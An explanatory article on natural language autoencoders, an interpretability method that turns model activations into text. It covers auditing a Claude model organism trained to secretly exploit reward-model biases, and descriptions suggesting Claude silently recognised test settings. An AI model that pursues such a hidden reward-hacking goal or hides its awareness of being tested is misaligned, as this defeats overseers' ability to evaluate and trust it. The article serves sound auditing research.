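Unlike an activation oracle, which is trained on questions with known answers, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to describe activations without any such answers. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second turns the text back into an activation. If the second model can rebuild the activation from the text alone, the text must contain much of the same information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a very similar one.

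### Two copies of the target

Both models start as copies of the model under study, the target. The first, the verbalizer, gets a prompt containing an instruction to describe a vector and one placeholder token. The software replaces that token's vector with the activation h, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description one token at a time.

The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description, and a small learned map turns its activation at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of h. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

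L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the NLA's average squared error is 0.15, its FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the descriptions don't have to convey its original length.

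### A warm start, then reinforcement learning

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore used a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about there. The verbalizer learned to write Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

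The next stage needs no summaries. For the open models, each step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor estimates the activation from each description.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that gave the smaller errors. If two descriptions have errors of 0.2 and 0.4, training favours the one with 0.2.
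4. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor so that its estimates move closer to h.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words, and gradients can't pass from ĥ back through the choice of a word. A penalty also keeps its writing close to how it wrote at the start. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain takes many more steps than the last. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

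### The audit without the training data

The main test used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploits supposed flaws in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA at a layer just before the middle of the model. The SAE that hadn't reliably helped agents find the model's goal was trained at the same layer, and both learned from generic text that didn't include the fictional Oxford study.

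The auditing agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the published auditing game. The agent could always talk to the suspect model, and the researchers varied its other tools. A run succeeded if the final report established that the suspect model knew its odd habits were documented reward-model biases, but not if the report only listed the habits.

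*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, reports that agents with the NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without the NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. These descriptions appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The SAE had shown only the separate quirks. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of quirks the agents found, but it helped them see what the quirks had in common. It also raised success rates when agents could search all the training data.

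A 13% success rate is low for a single audit, but an investigator could run the agent many times. Ten independent runs would produce at least one success about 75% of the time. Someone would still have to tell the right report from the wrong ones, which is harder when nobody knows the answer.

Anthropic's researchers had several advantages over an outsider. Their company had trained the model and knew its hidden goal, and earlier work at Anthropic had found a feature for reward-model bias at the layer they chose.

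### What the target's weights supply

An SAE starts from random weights, so it can learn only from the activations that its training text produces. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the faulty model, whose weights already hold what that model learned from the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that training on generic text teaches the verbalizer to put activations into words, and that it can apparently use this skill on concepts the text never mentions. An outsider who has the weights can make the same copy, so this method is a promising substitute for missing training data.

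It also makes it unclear what the descriptions mean. The verbalizer might detect chocolate in the activation, recall the Oxford study from its own weights, and write about a connection the target wasn't making at that moment. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which systems that describe activations often reported their own knowledge instead of the target's. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to discover the hidden goal, because the verbalizer got its knowledge from the target, but it matters to anyone who wants to know why the model put chocolate in a particular recipe.

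The effect of layer choice is some evidence that the activation matters as well. NLAs trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. If the verbalizer had just recalled the study whenever it detected a quirk, the layer should have made less difference.

This is bad news for outsiders who rely on ready-made NLAs. kitft's *NLA Models*, the collection released with the paper, has four pairs:

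| Target | Layer | Total layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | 62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 80 |

All four NLAs read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model or slightly later, a depth at which the audit would have failed. The researchers say NLAs seem to transfer well to fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they didn't study this carefully. Someone could therefore try the Llama NLA on the Llama copy of the reward-model organism. But the NLA's verbalizer comes from an ordinary Llama that was never trained on text about the Oxford study, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

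### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor makes it possible to steer a model by editing text. The investigator changes some words in a description, converts both versions into activations, and adds the scaled difference to the original activation:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, normally ending the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, and also replaced related words such as "habit" and "carrots". With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although steering worked only about half the time.

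The edit in that test may simply have made the model more likely to write the word "mouse". Another test avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked to give a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Steering with a random direction had less effect. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to recur when the researchers used the public API.

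The descriptions also suggested that Claude recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic reports signs of this on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from believing it was in a test. Making the prompts more realistic never raised the rate. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so these percentages are more useful for comparing situations than for estimating how sure the model is that it is being tested.

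An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before it switched languages, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. An investigator with only the weights could have formed the same suspicion but not confirmed it.

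### False claims that still help reconstruction

Many claims in the descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA. A judge model compared the descriptions with the original text and rated as correct 64% of claims about the text's theme, 28% of those about people or other named things, and 24% of those about details. In one example, the description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle the text didn't mention.

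Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. The reward does not penalise a false claim that helps the reconstructor. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean king still indicates that the text is about Korean royal history, which may bring ĥ close to h. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a description can identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does.

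Denamganaï proves the related point that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand the descriptions correctly. If the verbalizer swaps "cat" and "dog" in every description and the reconstructor swaps them back, the FVE stays the same, but a human reader is wrong about every cat and dog. In practice, such secret codes don't seem to be the main problem, since the FVE fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French.

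Zhang and Turner tested how much the warm start matters. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, and for one of them, they asked Claude to write false summaries. A judge model then scored how many claims were true of the text.

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
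| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, but one's claims were about ten times as likely to be plausible as the other's. Reinforcement learning made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible, whereas the rate of plausible claims stayed flat in Anthropic's models.

One reason may be that the false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly. A third NLA, trained only on the part of each summary about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Much of the score may therefore come from a few correct words at the end. Zhang and Turner used a small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic, so larger NLAs may do better.

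Reinforcement learning did remove useless text. In another run, every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and this statement disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The training seems good at removing useless words but much worse at removing false ones that help.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting themes more than details. They also recommend giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because true claims recurred more often in their tests. Both rules are based on claims about the input text, which anyone can check, so it is less certain that they also work for claims about the model's reasoning.

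### Do the descriptions add anything to the transcript?

An NLA may describe little more than the text the model has just read. Denamganaï reports that Audrey Anurin found the released NLAs to be mostly summarisers, and that another model's reconstructor could still use their descriptions, with some loss. According to *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a LessWrong post, a language model that saw only the text wrote descriptions that worked about as well as the verbalizer's.

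Denamganaï tested the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B on real conversations. A judge model read a description and tried to pick out a true account of the conversation. When the false options were accounts of other conversations, the judge scored 0.857 for Qwen, where guessing gives 0.5. When the false options were copies of the true account with one or two facts changed, it scored 0.615. It scored 0.563 on the same test with a description from an unrelated conversation, so the right description closed 12% of the gap between that score and a perfect one. For Gemma the figure was about 25%. With the transcript instead of the description, the judge was almost always right.

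Those facts were all in the transcript, so finding them didn't require an NLA. Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions would reveal something the transcript can't show, which is whether a hint changed the model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and then again without it. None of the 465 Qwen descriptions or the 630 Gemma descriptions mentioned a hint, although a linear probe on the same activations detected the hint's influence with an AUROC of about 0.73 for Qwen and between 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma. Denamganaï read only one position in each prompt, just before the answer, so descriptions of other positions might have mentioned the hint.

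A larger study reached a similar conclusion about behaviour that nobody had planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd responses from open-weight models and changed the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so in only one.

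An agent then had to predict whether a given change would alter the behaviour. For both Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, using NLAs, SAEs or activation oracles led to no better predictions than reading the transcript. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned the relevant concept and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. The result held for agents built on models from three companies.

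These failures are consistent with the audit. The reward-model organism had a secret that its transcripts didn't reveal, and narrow training may have left unusually clear traces of it. In most of the other tests, a good reader could work out a lot from the transcript, so the NLA had less to add.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that Qwen3-8B guessed a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This held for almost every wording of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen with the text alone, so for information of this kind, an outsider may do better by giving the transcript to a stronger model.

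A verbalizer might also miss some faults because the model can't put them into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention backdoors whose trigger the model may be unable to state, even though other tools can detect it. A verbalizer copied from that model might have the same limitation. The researchers are unsure how often this happens.

### What it costs and what outsiders have trained

For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. It took a day and a half on two nodes with eight H100s each, or 576 GPU-hours, which costs about $1,500 at the $2.60 an hour assumed earlier. The warm start costs extra. The NLA therefore costs slightly more than the estimate for one SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 37 times as many weights. To build an NLA for Kimi itself, an outsider would have to train a copy with a trillion weights and a truncated second copy.

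Reading activations with an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens of output. An SAE needs only one pass through a small network for each activation. An investigator with an NLA therefore has to choose which tokens to read, and could easily skip the ones that matter.

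Trying an NLA is free. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a website and API for the Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B NLAs. The default limit was 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens per request, so a 10,000-token transcript would take over five hours. They also invited outsiders to train and submit new NLAs.

Several outsiders have trained their own:

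- ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reads layer 42. Its FVE rose from 53% to about 78% after 800 steps.
- *nanoNLA gemma4 rl* covers layer 20 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its page calls it work in progress and warns that the evaluation used only 20 prompts.
- *Activation Verbalizer (Layer 24, Karvonen injection)* is a verbalizer for Qwen3-8B that has had only the warm start.
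- AlexWortega's *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* adapts Anthropic's code to a much smaller model.

Outsiders can reproduce the training, at least on models of up to 27 billion weights. The FVE figures are hard to compare, though, because they depend on how the baseline is calculated. The Gemma 4 page notes that another common method would raise its score by about ten percentage points.

It may also be possible to reuse an NLA on a different model. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* fitted a linear map from Qwen2.5-7B's activations to those of Gemma 3 27B and used it to translate 45 of Qwen's SAE features. Gemma's verbalizer described them much as Qwen's own did. This could save a lot of training, but a verbalizer from another model has none of the suspect model's private knowledge, and that knowledge is probably why the original audit worked.

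### Making the descriptions more reliable

Bazzani and Mossing, working with Anthropic on Qwen3-8B, tried to fix several of these problems. They gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once instead of one. This helped it describe concepts that are clearest in early layers, including words that some model organisms had learned to hide. It might also make the choice of layer matter less in an audit, although they didn't test it on the reward-model organism.

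To reduce false claims, researchers had Claude reward true statements and penalise false ones. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a text about a Korean language event, the ordinary NLA named the wrong university, while the one trained with this reward throughout wrote only that the setting was probably a university. Adding the reward for just the last 50 steps made the checkable claims more accurate and caused much less vagueness.

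Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing only the average reduced the amount of output needed. With windows of 64 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript would need about 80,000 tokens of output instead of five million. A sign that lasts for many tokens survives averaging. For example, when Qwen invented a record it couldn't look up, descriptions of wider windows revealed the invention more often, up to the length of the invented passage. But a concept present on only one token makes up a 64th of the average, and the secret words became harder to find.

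Longer training didn't always help. Every test score improved during the first 100 steps, but some, including those for dating books and for describing how the model solved mathematics problems, later fell even as reconstruction kept improving. Anyone who trains an NLA for auditing should save several checkpoints and compare them on tasks with known answers, because the checkpoint with the highest FVE may not be the most useful.
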